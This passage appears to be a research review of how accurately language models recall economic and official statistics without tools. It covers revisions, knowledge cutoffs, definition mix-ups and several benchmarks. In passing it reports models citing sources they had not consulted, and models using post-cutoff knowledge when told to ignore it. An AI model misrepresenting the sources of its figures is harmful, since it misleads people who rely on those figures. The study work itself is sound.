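The models recalled official statistics much more accurately. Kotawala asked Opus and Sonnet for US unemployment and 12-month consumer price inflation, each for 30 months between 1980 and 2024. The correlation between recalled and published figures was at least 0.995 for both models on both series. All 60 unemployment answers were within 0.25 points, but Kotawala notes that this is a weak test because the rate usually moves by only about 0.1 point a month. A model could give a neighbouring month's figure and still pass. Inflation is a better test because it ranged from about −2 to 14 percent in the sample. All of Opus's inflation answers passed, as did 93 percent of Sonnet's.

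In a similar test on the average monthly temperature of the contiguous United States, Sonnet and GPT-5.4 both reached correlations of about 0.99, but only 36 percent of Sonnet's answers and 20 percent of GPT-5.4's came within half a degree Fahrenheit. Their average errors were 1.6 and 1.8 degrees. A high correlation is especially easy to achieve here because July is always much hotter than January, so a model needs only a rough idea of the seasons. Opus's correlation was just 0.45 because four of its 30 answers were departures from the long-run average instead of temperatures. Without those four, it was 0.995.

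### Comparing, reasoning and asking again

Sonnet's recalled monthly returns had a correlation of 0.98 with the true values, but it did about as well as chance when asked only to name the better of two months. Kotawala tested it on 60 pairs of months from the same series. Sonnet answered 40 and got 52.5 percent of those right. With a stricter prompt, it answered all 60 and got 55 percent right.

Kotawala's explanation is that a series name and a date together trigger one specific value, and that the model cannot internally recall two such values and compare them. If so, asking for both numbers first and then comparing them should help, but Kotawala did not test this. The test also did not include Opus, and Haiku declined to answer for nearly every pair.

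Models get some comparisons mostly right. In *The Memorization Problem*, Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025) asked GPT-4o which of two stock indices had done better in a given month, and it was right 83 to 87 percent of the time. Market reports often state which index did better, but hardly anyone compares an index's performance in March 1987 with its performance in October 2003. A model may therefore have learned the first kind of comparison as a separate fact.

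Asking Sonnet to think step by step made its recall worse. The share of answers within 0.25 points fell from 34 to 15 percent, and the error grew in 54 of the 73 months that Kotawala tested both ways. This seems to contradict WikiProfile, where thinking recovered many facts that models had failed to recall directly, but the two tests differed in method as well as subject. Calderon and colleagues used the thinking modes that developers had trained into the models, while Kotawala added an instruction to the prompt and capped the response at 384 tokens. The result still makes sense for this kind of question, because reasoning can supply clues to the name of a music club but few to whether the market rose 1.3 or 1.8 percent in some month, and it may lead the model to abandon the value it would otherwise have given.

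Repeating the question is no better as a check. At temperature 1, two answers from Sonnet for the same month agreed within 0.25 points in 93 percent of cases. Only 38 percent of its answers were that close to the true value, so Sonnet must have repeated many of its wrong values almost unchanged. The offline Llama model in the 1973 trial produced new figures every time, which at least showed that they were unreliable. In older models, Moayeri and colleagues found a correlation of only about 0.3 to 0.4 between the spread of five answers and the size of the error for most of their statistics.

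### Recent months and invented series

Kotawala also asked for 14 months of the market series, from January 2025 to February 2026, which were probably near or beyond the models' knowledge cutoffs. Opus gave a number for eight of these months and Sonnet for three, although both had answered nearly every question about earlier months. The correlations with the actual values were still 0.99 and 0.98 for the months they answered. Kotawala concludes that these models decline to answer at the edge of their training data instead of inventing values. The refusals support this well, but the correlations add little, because Sonnet's is based on three months and only one of those answers was within 0.25 points of the actual value.

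Kotawala made up names for five nonexistent return series, such as the "Gleason-Zeta volatility-conditioned residual factor", and asked eight models for each one's return in each of 12 months. The three Claude models declined all 180 questions, while the five models from OpenAI, DeepSeek and Meta gave a number in 295 of 300 cases. Ability doesn't explain the difference, because GPT-5.4 and its smallest version, GPT-5.4 nano, behaved almost alike here even though nano could barely recall any real returns.

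A model that declines questions about an invented series may still give a number when it fails to recall a real value. Opus gave a number for 196 of 200 questions about the five sister series, and at most 12 percent of its answers on any one series were close. Whether a model answers seems to depend on whether it recognizes the name of the series. Llama 3.1 8B shows a cruder version of this pattern. It declined every question about French's series but answered all 40 about the S&P 500 and got about one right.

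The text of an answer may not show how uncertain the model was. OpenAI lets users see the probabilities of the most likely candidates for each token, so Kotawala could measure the entropy of GPT-5.4's first two tokens. Entropy is zero if one token has all the probability and rises as the probability is spread more widely. The average entropy was 0.21 bits for the market series, 0.78 for the sister series on profitability and 1.14 for the invented names.

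### How often a value has to appear

Nobody outside the companies knows how many times a given figure appeared in a commercial model's training text. Kotawala therefore trained a small open model, Qwen 2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters, on an invented monthly series of random numbers with two decimals. Each value appeared 0, 1, 5 or 20 times in the training text, with filler to keep the total length the same. Training went through the text eight times, so a value that appeared in it five times came up 40 times in total.

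Kotawala then compared the probabilities that the model gave to five candidate values for each of 30 months: the true value, the same number with the opposite sign, the adjacent month's value, a value from another invented series and a random number. By chance, the true value would rank first 20 percent of the time.

| Mentions of each value | True value ranked first, % |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 13 |
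| 5 | 67 |
| 20 | 93 |

A single mention made almost no difference. The figure for five mentions is the average of four training runs, which varied a good deal but all beat chance.

Kotawala also asked the model to write the value itself. With five mentions, the best of the four runs ranked the true value first among five candidates for 29 of the 30 months but wrote it correctly for only five months, and the written answers across all four runs had almost no correlation with the true values. With 20 mentions, the model wrote all 30 values exactly. The gap between storage and recall therefore appears with numbers too, which suggests that tests of written answers underestimate what commercial models have stored. However, part of the gap comes from the test, because ranking five candidates is much easier than answering an open question.

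When the true value did not rank first, the adjacent month's value usually did, in all six errors in one run and 11 of 15 in another. Kotawala takes this as a sign that the model looks values up by date but can't always separate neighbouring dates. The list of candidates favoured this error, because the adjacent month's value was the only wrong number from the same series. But the explanation is plausible, and such an error would be very hard to spot in a real statistic that changes slowly. The experiment used a small model that learned only one series, in the same question format as the test, and a large model trained on ordinary text with thousands of series scattered through it may behave differently.

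### Exact in some years, poor in others

Lopez-Lira and his co-authors ran a larger test of economic data on one older model, GPT-4o, whose training data end in October 2023. They asked for monthly values (quarterly for GDP) from January 1990 onwards, and for values after the cutoff as a comparison. For GDP growth, inflation, housing starts and payrolls, they asked for the first published estimate and checked the answers against it.

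The table gives the average size of the error, in percentage points for the first four series and as a percentage of the true value for the last three. VIX is an index of expected stock market volatility. For the last three series, Lopez-Lira and colleagues also report separate results for the nine years before the cutoff.

| Statistic | 1990 to September 2023 | October 2014 to September 2023 | After the cutoff |
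|---|---|---|---|
| GDP growth | 0.15 | | 0.95 |
| Inflation | 0.04 | | 0.38 |
| Unemployment rate | 0.03 | | 0.26 |
| 10-year Treasury yield | 0.06 | | 0.48 |
| Housing starts | 3.92% | 1.06% | 8.54% |
| VIX | 6.74% | 0.34% | 21.14% |
| Monthly change in payrolls | 66.30% | 0.00% | 97.44% |

GPT-4o recalled the monthly change in US payroll employment essentially without error for 108 months in a row, but its average error over the whole period since 1990 was 66 percent. That average exaggerates the contrast a little, because payrolls barely change in some months. If employment rose by 10,000 and the model answered 40,000, the error would be 300 percent. Even so, the model's recall of earlier years must have been much worse, and the other two series show the same pattern. Lopez-Lira and colleagues suggest this is because recent figures appear more often in the training text.

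GPT-4o's average error on the unemployment rate was 0.03 points. The official rate has only one decimal place, so the smallest possible error is 0.1 point. If every error was that small, about 30 percent of the months were wrong, and if some were larger, fewer months were wrong. GPT-4o's answers also implied the right direction of change from the previous month only 83 percent of the time, because an error of 0.1 point can change the direction. These errors hardly matter for a general idea of the labour market in 1997, but they do matter for a chart of monthly changes.

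GPT-4o's average error on the S&P 500's daily closing level was 0.61 percent for dates before its training cutoff and 16.87 percent for dates after it. When the prompt included the levels of the two previous days, the error after the cutoff was only 0.64 percent, although the model could not have memorized the answer. Recall was thus about as accurate, on average, as an estimate from the two previous days' levels. It was much better at the direction of the daily change, which it got right 81 percent of the time, compared with 54 percent for the estimates.

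GPT-4o also recalled the levels of an index much better than the changes between them. Its average error on monthly S&P 500 returns was about the same before the cutoff (3.36) as after it (3.20), although it got the sign right for 85 percent of the earlier months and only 42 percent of the later ones. A monthly return can be calculated from two month-end levels, but the model evidently didn't do this when asked for the return directly. Good recall of levels therefore doesn't guarantee good recall of growth rates. Opus 4.7's perfect score on 40 monthly S&P 500 returns suggests that newer models have improved, at least for the most famous index.

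GPT-4o also gave little warning that its figures might be wrong. Its stated confidence was only weakly related to its errors, and for unemployment there was almost no relation. After the cutoff, it still gave a figure in at least 105 of 108 cases for the seven statistics in the table. It gave no figure for about a fifth of daily stock index levels, but the Claude models in Kotawala's test declined a larger share of recent months.

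Memorized figures can also affect answers to questions that don't ask for them, which is why economists worry about testing forecasts on past data. Kotawala asked Sonnet to rate investor sentiment in a given month from −1 to +1. The ratings correlated with the true stock return at 0.74, but this fell to 0.02 after Kotawala controlled for the returns Sonnet recalled. Lopez-Lira and colleagues told GPT-4o to ignore everything after 2010 and forecast whether quarterly GDP growth would exceed 2.5 percent. It was right for 98 percent of the quarters between 2010 and its real training cutoff, and for 40 percent of the handful of quarters after that cutoff.

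### From countries to counties

All of these series describe the United States, which probably has more English text written about it than any other country. WorldBench shows how much that may matter, though its models date from 2023. Moayeri and colleagues asked 20 models 2,225 questions each, covering 11 World Bank statistics, such as population, unemployment, maternal mortality and carbon dioxide emissions per person, for about 200 countries. They measured error as the difference between the answer and the true value, divided by the larger of the two, so an answer of 6 for a true value of 10 has an error of 0.4.

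Most models had an average error near 0.4, and the best had 0.19. The average over all models was 0.32 for North America and for Europe and Central Asia, but 0.46 for sub-Saharan Africa. It rose from 0.35 for high-income countries to 0.48 for low-income ones. The 15 countries with the smallest errors were all high-income, and the 15 with the largest were all low-income. Some statistics were much easier to recall than others. The best model's average error on population was 3.6 percent.

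The World Bank publishes its figures for rich and poor countries in the same tables, so the tables alone can't explain the gap. Moayeri and colleagues suspect that it comes from differences in the amount of training data, which fits the evidence that models learn facts from repeated and varied mentions. A country's size seems to matter little, since population and GDP were at most weakly correlated with the error. The scoring also added some error, because the standard question named no year and the correct answer was an average of the last three years. A model that recalled one year's figure exactly could therefore still miss it. Thirteen of the 20 models came closest to the figures for 2021, which suggests that their information was already slightly old.

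Some models cited a source they had not consulted, although the prompt asked only for a number. The average error in the 650 answers that mentioned the World Bank was 0.465, no better than in answers without a source.

Organizations that work with public data have also begun to test models. USAFacts' *AI & Tech* page presents USABench, an open-source test of accuracy on US government data, but gives no scores. The Urban Institute tested models on questions about education and workforce data. According to Giving Compass's summary, the models sometimes answered a different question from the one asked, and the errors were hard to detect.

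*LocalBench* (Gao, Xu and Thebault-Spieker, 2025) tested models on local statistics, using 34 indicators from the census and other official sources for 180 US counties, 60 each from urban, suburban and rural areas. Half of the 6,120 questions asked for a number, such as a county's median household income, and half asked for a comparison between two counties. The 13 model set-ups included GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, and two of the set-ups had web search.

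No model reached 15.5 percent on the numerical questions, while the best result on narrative questions about the counties was 56.8 percent. The two scores aren't strictly comparable, because the narrative questions come from Reddit threads and local news, but the gap is too large to dismiss. Models that recall national unemployment to within a tenth of a point in most months evidently recall a county's income or farming statistics less accurately.

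In the Bank of England's test, Buckmann and colleagues found that Llama 3 8B's answers for county statistics other than population clustered on a few distinct values. The model usually gave several values within the same state, so it wasn't simply repeating one value for each state. It seems to give a figure typical of similar counties, which would explain why its unemployment answers ranked the counties fairly well but seldom matched the published numbers.

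## How do models mix up periods, revisions, definitions and sources?

Some wrong answers from memory are published figures for another quarter, an older edition or a slightly different measure. They are harder to catch than invented figures because someone who searches for the number may well find it, perhaps on the website of the right statistical office.

### One quarter, four growth rates

The growth of the US economy in the third quarter of 2026 has at least four defensible values. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) publishes an early figure and then revises it. BEA's *GDP (Advance Estimate), 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026), released on October 29, put growth at 3.4 percent. BEA raised this to 4.3 percent on November 25, according to Brown's *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (2026). The figure may change again, as a third estimate is due on December 23, according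 to EconoTimes' *Trump Calls for Probe After U.S. Q3 GDP Growth Revised to 4.3%* (2026).

Both figures are annual rates, which show how much the economy would grow in a year if it kept up the quarter's pace. The UK figures for 1973 show growth within the quarter itself. If a is the annual rate and q the quarter-on-quarter rate, both written as fractions, then

1 + a = (1 + q)⁴, so q = (1 + a)^(1/4) − 1.

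For an annual rate of 4.3 percent, q is 0.0106, or about 1.1 percent.

| Edition | Annual rate, % | Quarter on quarter, % |
|---|---|---|
| First estimate, October 29 | 3.4 | 0.8 |
| Revised estimate, November 25 | 4.3 | 1.1 |

A model that answers "1.1 percent" without naming the measure seems to be wrong by more than three points, although the figure is right.

Even the phrase "4.3 percent in the third quarter" doesn't identify the year. BEA's *Gross Domestic Product, 3rd Quarter 2025 (Initial Estimate) and Corporate Profits (Preliminary)* (2025) gave the same growth rate for the third quarter of 2025, and a month later BEA's *Gross Domestic Product, 3rd Quarter 2025 (Updated Estimate)* (2026) raised it to 4.4 percent. The training data of a model trained on both years' news would contain almost the same sentence about two different quarters.

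### The Federal Reserve study

Two economists at the US Federal Reserve and a co-author at Carnegie Mellon University looked for such mix-ups in a model's answers. Crane, Karra and Soto (2025), in *Total Recall?*, tested the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without search or other tools. They asked for quarterly values of four US series, going back to the 1940s:

- the unemployment rate, averaged over the quarter
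- inflation, measured as the change in consumer prices over four quarters
- the growth of real GDP since the previous quarter, at an annual rate
- the growth of industrial production since the previous quarter, at an annual rate

The prompt asked for the fully revised value and told the model to reason step by step. Early versions produced many ranges and non-answers, so Crane and colleagues added an instruction to always give a single number. Their results therefore can't show how often the model would otherwise have declined to answer.

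The model answered each question ten times, and the answers were averaged. For GDP growth in a given quarter, the ten answers had an average standard deviation of about 0.8 percentage points, so someone who asks only once should expect a somewhat larger error than that of the averaged answers. Setting the temperature to zero hardly reduced this spread.

The table gives the root mean squared error in percentage points. This is the square root of the average squared error, so large misses weigh more than small ones.

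| Decade | Unemployment | Inflation | GDP growth | Industrial production growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1940s | 0.67 | 1.41 | 4.37 | 14.66 |
| 1950s | 0.36 | 1.46 | 3.68 | 13.45 |
| 1960s | 0.11 | 0.38 | 3.12 | 7.41 |
| 1970s | 0.27 | 1.19 | 3.54 | 7.59 |
| 1980s | 0.12 | 0.91 | 2.36 | 5.25 |
| 1990s | 0.08 | 0.23 | 1.12 | 3.74 |
| 2000s | 0.10 | 0.30 | 1.28 | 2.77 |
| 2010s | 0.07 | 0.15 | 1.07 | 2.60 |

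The model recalled unemployment since 1990 to within about a tenth of a percentage point. Its error on GDP growth was about a full point even in the 2010s, when the economy usually grew by 2 to 3 percent a year. Its growth figures followed recessions and recoveries but missed many of the quarterly swings. Its inflation figures for years before 1990 were often half a point to a point too high.

Growth and inflation varied more in the early decades, and a model that answers with a smoothed average makes larger errors when the true values vary more. So the larger errors for those decades need not mean that the model had seen less text about them.

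GPT-4o did much better in the test by Lopez-Lira and his co-authors, with an average error of 0.15 points on GDP growth since 1990. Crane and colleagues suggest that the model or the prompt may explain the difference. Their instruction to reason step by step could have contributed, because a similar instruction worsened a later Sonnet model's recall in Kotawala's test. The two studies also summarize errors differently, and Lopez-Lira's team checked GDP answers against first estimates instead of revised ones.

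### A blend of two editions

Crane and colleagues also asked for the first print of GDP growth, the figure that the statistical office originally published. A model that kept the editions apart would follow the revised series when asked for revised figures, and the first prints would not help to predict its answers. To check this, they fitted the following equation to the quarters from 1980 to 2019:

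answer = w × revised figure + (1 − w) × first print.

The best fit gave the revised figure a weight of 0.59 and the first print a weight of 0.41. If the first print for a quarter was 2.0 percent and the revised figure is 3.0 percent, the equation predicts an answer of 0.59 × 3.0 + 0.41 × 2.0, or about 2.6 percent, which matches neither figure.

When the prompt asked for the first print, the weights were 0.66 for the first print and 0.34 for the revised figure, which gives an answer of about 2.3 percent in the same example. Asking for the first print therefore moved the answer toward it, but only by about a quarter of the gap between the two figures.

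The weights are estimated across 160 quarters, so they don't prove that the model blends the two figures in every answer. The same weights could result if the model recalled the revised figure exactly for some quarters and the first print for others. It could also give different editions in different runs, which would look like a blend once the runs were averaged. GDP figures are revised several times, so an answer between the first print and the latest figure might be an intermediate edition. The fit is also loose, with a typical error of 1.4 points, which is larger than the gap between the two figures in the example. Even so, the first prints also helped predict the "revised" answers in a less restrictive version of the equation, which is hard to explain if the model had kept the editions separate.

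The model may confuse first published figures with revised ones partly because newspapers report the first figures widely, while later revisions interest mainly analysts. In four of the six decades from the 1960s to the 2010s, the model's error was smaller when it was asked for first published figures. In the 2010s, the error was 0.55 points for those figures and 1.07 for revised figures, which economic historians usually want.

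### Neighbouring periods and release dates

The evidence that the model also blends neighbouring quarters is weaker. Its GDP answers were much smoother than actual growth, as if it had averaged several quarters. To test whether later quarters affected its answers, Crane and colleagues asked for first prints again and told the model not to use data for any later period. They then compared its error for each quarter with the next quarter's surprise, which is actual growth minus the growth professional forecasters had expected. Forecasters had not foreseen that difference, so it should be unrelated to the errors of a model that uses only earlier information.

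The simple comparison showed no relationship, but one appeared after Crane and colleagues controlled for expected growth and for growth in the current and two previous quarters. When growth in the next quarter beat the forecast by one point, the model's answer for the current quarter was about 0.27 points higher before 1990 and 0.16 points higher after, excluding 2020. Over the whole period, including 2020, the effect was close to zero. Crane and colleagues call this evidence preliminary, and it also depends on the forecasters having used the available information well. It is consistent with Kotawala's experiment, in which the small model often ranked an adjacent month's value first when it was wrong.

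When a statistic changes little from month to month, a model can recall the wrong month's figure and still be marked correct. Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested models with multiple-choice questions about monthly US economic figures and share prices in *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*. For 47 percent of the numerical questions, knowing the previous month's value was enough to pick the right option, so they excluded these questions when measuring knowledge.

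Models can also be wrong about when a figure became public. Crane and colleagues asked Claude to imagine that it was 5 p.m. on each day of a 60-week period from January 2014, and to name the latest month for which data were available for each of 13 monthly indicators. On 20.2 percent of days, more than half of the answers for at least one indicator named a month whose data the statistical office had not yet published. No single indicator had this problem on more than 7 percent of days, but the combined share was higher because the errors fell on different days.

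Some of these mistakes were reasonable. The US jobs report for December 2014 came out unusually late, on January 9, 2015, and the model apparently answered as if it had come out on January 2. The model more often made the opposite error, naming an old month when newer data were available. Crane and colleagues tried telling the model to treat new data as available once it was 51 percent sure they were out. This improved its answers on construction spending but worsened those on consumer prices, because the model now too often treated new data as available before their release.

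### What newer models show

Claude 3.5 Sonnet is more than two years old, and newer models recall many statistics better, as Claude Opus 4.7's inflation answers in Kotawala's test show. In a multiple-choice test by Qian and colleagues, GPT-5 chose the right option for 76 percent of 1,340 facts, compared with 54 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2, 50 percent for GPT-4o and 43 percent for Llama 3.3 70B. Guessing would give about 27 percent. Qian and colleagues scored the economic figures against the first published values, but the wrong options were evenly spaced values, not later revisions. The results therefore show better recall, but not whether newer models can tell first published values from revised ones.

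Telling a model to answer from an earlier date doesn't stop it from using what it learned about later events. Qian and colleagues asked models to predict each figure, first without a date and then as if it were the end of the previous month. With the date, GPT-5 claimed to already know the outcome for 1 percent of questions, down from 39 percent, but its accuracy fell only from 76 to 75 percent. When told that it was December 31, 2020, and asked to predict Intel's closing share price for January 2021, it picked the exact figure, $55.51, from four options.

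*Teaching Large Language Models When Not to Know* (2026) describes the same failure. Stating the cutoff worked better than describing a historical setting, and putting the cutoff before the question worked better than putting it after. Neither change taught the model to check whether its answer depended on information from after the cutoff.

### Stated and effective cutoffs

Claude 3.5 Sonnet's errors began to grow before its stated knowledge cutoff of April 2024, roughly doubling over the preceding year for most of the four series. Crane and colleagues suggest that this is because less text about the latest quarters exists when a company collects its training data. News reports appear at once, but books and academic papers may follow years later. Each error estimate covers only six quarters, so the exact size of the rise is uncertain.

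The model also gave figures for every quarter it was asked about after the cutoff, up to early 2027. Its reasoning shows that it was forecasting, which the prompt more or less forced it to do. The figures followed a smooth trend and missed the weak GDP growth at the start of 2025.

The same version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet shows a similar decline on questions about the news. In *LLMLagBench*, Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) asked models 1,713 questions about events from 2021 to 2025 and used a statistical method to find the event dates at which scores dropped. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score dropped for events from September 2023 onward and again for events from March 2024 onward.

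Claude Sonnet 4, with a stated cutoff of January 2025, had partial knowledge of an even longer period. It averaged 1.25 out of 2 for events before February 2023, 0.93 for events from then until December 2024, and 0.05 after that. The first drop may mean that later training covered recent events less fully. But the model also declined more questions, with the share rising from 29 to 47 percent, so greater caution could explain some of the drop.

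In *Dated Data* (2024), Cheng, Marone and colleagues introduced the term "effective cutoff" for the date of the source version that best matches a model's knowledge. They collected monthly versions of 5,000 often-edited Wikipedia articles and checked which versions each model assigned the highest probability. The RedPajama models' training data included a March 2023 copy of Wikipedia, but the models best matched versions from 2019.

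Cheng and colleagues found two causes. A new crawl of the web picks up many old pages, including outdated copies of articles on other sites. Developers try to remove duplicates, but their software misses copies that differ slightly, so many old versions can outweigh a single current one. The same could easily happen to statistics such as those on the two ONS pages for 1973.

A model's effective cutoff also depends on the kind of fact. Pęzik and colleagues put Llama 3.3's cutoff for news at about October 2023, close to the stated date of December 2023. Qian and colleagues found that its accuracy on monthly financial and economic facts fell to chance after the second quarter of 2021, although its self-reported knowledge of such facts extended to early 2023. The two groups used different methods, but the gap of more than two years between the news and statistics cutoffs suggests that a model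 can recall recent events without recalling statistics from the same period.

*FinCutBench* (Li, Wan and colleagues, 2026) tested more recent models on 200 multiple-choice questions for each month from January 2023 to September 2026. The questions cover economic policy, industries and financial markets in China and the United States. The last column of the table gives the month when a model's accuracy fell to its later, low level, according to a curve fitted to the scores.

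| Model | Stated cutoff | Accuracy reaches its low level |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | April 30, 2026 | June 2026 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | February 16, 2026 | June 2026 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | March 2026 | March 2026 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | June 2026 | June 2026 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | February 2025 | February 2025 |

GPT-5.6 Sol seems to recall some facts from after its stated cutoff, although its estimated cutoff could be off by a few months. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) also warns that a model's knowledge can extend a few months past the stated date, and treats the release date as the only safe upper limit. Later facts may enter the training data by accident, or through people who help train the model after pretraining. Even when the estimated and stated cutoffs match exactly, a model's knowledge may be incomplete before that date. Haiku 5.5's accuracy began to fall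 in October 2025, eight months before its cutoff.

These dates can greatly affect how well a model recalls numbers. Li and colleagues asked for the quarterly earnings per share of 50 large US companies and accepted answers within five cents or 10 percent of the true value, whichever was larger. GPT-5.6 Sol got 87 percent right for results published before its accuracy began to fall, but only 31 percent for results published after its accuracy had reached its low level. Much of that 31 percent probably comes from guesses that fell within the generous margin. Haiku 5.5 fell only from 40 to 30 percent, and an older model that knew neither period fell by almost as much as Haiku 5.5 on the same questions.

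Revisions can make a correctly recalled figure out of date. BEA's *GDP (Third Estimate), Industries, Corporate Profits, State GDP, and State Personal Income* (April 9, 2026) put growth in the fourth quarter of 2025 at 0.5 percent, down from 0.7 percent in the previous estimate. By November 25, the chart in Brown's article showed 0.2 percent. A model with a training cutoff at the end of April could have learned the 0.5 percent figure, but almost certainly not the 0.2 percent one.

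### Old information presented as a current forecast

*ChatMacro* (Alam, Boyle and colleagues, 2026) tested how an older model answers questions about the present. The researchers, from the San Francisco Fed and two universities, asked GPT-4 Turbo for US inflation in the current month and the next twelve, without internet access. They repeated the question every hour from May 13, 2024 to June 30, 2025, giving the current date in each prompt. OpenAI had published two cutoff dates for the model, April 2023 and December 2023, and the researchers used the earlier one.

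The model's forecasts started from about the same level and followed nearly the same path over the next twelve months, whether it made them in 2024 or in 2025. Having the date evidently did not make up for the missing data, so the forecasts were stale.

Alam and colleagues also asked for forecasts as of earlier dates, from January 2019 to April 2024, for which the true figures were already public. The table compares the model's estimates for the current month with the Cleveland Fed's daily estimates.

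| Months | Mean squared error, GPT-4 Turbo | Mean squared error, Cleveland Fed | Wrong direction, GPT-4 Turbo | Wrong direction, Cleveland Fed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2019 to April 2023, asked later | 0.217 | 0.098 | 24% | 18% |
| May 2023 to April 2024, asked later | 0.230 | 0.018 | 67% | 8% |
| May 2024 to June 2025, asked at the time | 0.080 | 0.011 | 54% | 15% |

GPT-4 Turbo's error was smallest in the last period because inflation changed little. Its mean squared error of 0.080 corresponds to a typical miss of less than 0.3 points, so many of its estimates would have looked reasonable. But its error was about seven times the Cleveland Fed's, compared with about twice before April 2023, and it got the direction of change wrong more than half the time. When Alam and colleagues added the top ten Bing results to the prompt, the forecasts moved more but did not necessarily become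 more accurate.

The forecasts for earlier dates made the opposite mistake by using information from later periods. When asked to forecast May 2022 inflation as if it were May 2021, the model answered 8.6 percent in 17.5 percent of cases. The actual rate was 8.53 percent, but inflation had not exceeded 5 percent in the ten years before May 2021. The model had most likely learned the later figure and used it even though the prompt told it not to.

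### Similar names for different measures

A simple request can match many statistics. In slides for *Why the official statistics community needs StatGPT*, Tebrake (2025) of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) considers a request for growth and inflation indicators for the G7 countries. He lists 20 places a user might look and 11 indicators that might fit, including a "GDP price index" and a "GDP price deflator".

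Unemployment has a similar problem, because a news story could use the word for either of two US rates. The official rate, U-3, counts people who have no job, are available for work and have recently looked for it. A broader rate, U-6, adds people who want a job but have stopped looking recently, and people who work part-time because they can't find full-time work. Suppose a town has a labour force of 100, of whom four are unemployed and three work part-time because they can't find full-time work. One more person wants a job but has stopped looking. U-3 is 4 out of 100, or 4 percent. U-6 counts all eight people and adds the one who stopped looking to the labour force, so it is 8 out of 101, or 7.9 percent.

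Researchers who test models also have to choose a definition. For inflation, Crane and colleagues used a four-quarter change in seasonally adjusted prices, while Qian and colleagues used a 12-month change without seasonal adjustment. An answer that is right in one test could be slightly wrong in the other.

There is little measured evidence that models swap definitions. The clearest case is in Kotawala's test, where Opus 4.7 gave departures from the average temperature in four answers. Tebrake gives a less clear example, in which an AI tool put a country's government debt at 117.1 percent of GDP. The IMF's figures in October 2024 were 123.256 percent for gross debt and 97.594 percent for net debt. The tool's answer matches neither, so it could come from another edition or publisher, or the tool could have made it up.

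None of this shows how common such swaps are. Researchers could measure their frequency by comparing each wrong answer with the published values for related definitions. For example, if a model gave 1.1 percent for the annual rate of US growth in the third quarter of 2026, they would record a swap instead of an ordinary error.

### Figures without a publisher or date

Training text often separates a figure from the details that identify it. A news story may report that the economy grew by 4.3 percent "last quarter", with the year only in the page header or web address. If a developer's software keeps only the main text, the model is trained on the number without its date. Other sites repeat the number without naming the release it came from. Crane and colleagues give unclear dates as one reason a model might confuse first published figures with revisions.

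Text can also reach a model through websites other than its original publisher's. Cheng and colleagues tested a set of models called FalconRW, which were trained on a web collection that excluded Wikipedia's own site. The models still matched particular versions of Wikipedia articles, because other websites had copied the text.

When publishers give different values, a model may retain only the more common one. Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Blind Men and the Elephant* with ElephantBench, a set of 1,094 questions to which reliable sources give conflicting answers. To find these conflicts, they searched web pages that quality filters would normally remove from training data. They kept a question only if independent sources supported each answer and human reviewers approved it. One question is about Mother Teresa's date of birth, which some sources give as August 26, 1910 and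 others as August 27.

The researchers asked 32 models these questions without giving them search or documents. An answer counted as complete if it included every verified account and had no errors, and as partial if it left out at least one account but had no errors. The table gives results for some of the strongest models, in percent.

| Model | Complete | Partial | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 52.4 | 45.3 | 2.4 |
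| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 50.4 | 47.4 | 2.2 |
| GPT-5.5 | 50.2 | 47.2 | 2.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 45.0 | 52.2 | 2.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 44.2 | 50.5 | 5.4 |

A test that accepts either date would mark these models correct on nearly every question, yet about half of their answers omit a verified account. Results were much worse on questions about government and civic affairs, where an average of 12.0 percent of answers across all 32 models were complete and 55.6 percent were partial. These questions are probably the closest to official statistics, although few of them may involve the kind of revision that BEA makes.

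Pan and colleagues counted the documents supporting each account in their own collection, as a stand-in for the models' training data. Models were more likely to recall a correct answer when the more common account had more supporting documents, and more likely to give both accounts when the less common one did. This suggests that a revised statistic has to appear often on the web before a model will reliably recall it alongside a well-known first figure.

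A model that gives a partial answer may still have stored the other account. Thinking raised GPT-5.6 Sol's share of complete answers by 14 points, so the model must have stored many accounts that it otherwise left out. In some other cases, a model gave both accounts without thinking, but with thinking it treated one as the consensus and dropped the other. ElephantBench therefore partly measures which accounts models include in their answers, as well as which they have stored.

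Recalling a figure and naming its publisher are separate tasks, and a plausible name is weak evidence of where the figure came from. Alam and colleagues asked GPT-4 Turbo to list the information sources for its inflation forecasts. It named sensible ones, such as the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, the Federal Reserve and the IMF, but they found no significant correlation between the sources it named and the forecasts it gave. Telling the model to leave out various agencies' forecasts also made little difference to its accuracy.

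These were forecasts, which may have no single source, so the result may not fully apply to recalled figures. But models in the WorldBench test were no more accurate when they cited the World Bank, and many models in the study by Smith and colleagues attached wrong details to real academic papers. A model can also work out the publisher from the question alone. The Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes US consumer price data, so its name would look right beside almost any US inflation figure, whichever edition it came from and even if the model had made it up.

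## How often are frontier models right, wrong or unwilling to answer without tools?

Most tests on economic figures covered only a few models, several of which are now old. Two public tests compare many more of the leading ("frontier") models on a wider range of facts. SimpleQA Verified has 1,000 questions on subjects such as politics, science, art and sport. AA-Omniscience has 3,000 questions on 42 professional topics in fields such as law, health and business. Both are closed-book, and their makers deliberately chose hard questions, so the scores should understate how often a model answers everyday questions correctly.

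### How researchers picked the questions

*SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) is Google's cleaned-up version of SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 questions that OpenAI released in late 2024. Human workers wrote the original questions, and OpenAI selected ones that were difficult for GPT-4. The Google team removed near-duplicates (119 of the original questions were about the founding of Colombian municipalities), balanced the topics and answer types, and dropped or corrected questions on which sources disagreed. They also removed 809 questions whose source websites restrict AI companies' use of their pages. The remaining facts come from sites that developers are freer to train on, so they are probably easier to recall than equally obscure facts from restricted sites.

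When Haas and colleagues had to choose between questions, they preferred ones that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had all got wrong. They finally removed another 73 questions that the leading models all got right. That last step alone lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 58.4 to 55.6 percent, although the model had not changed.

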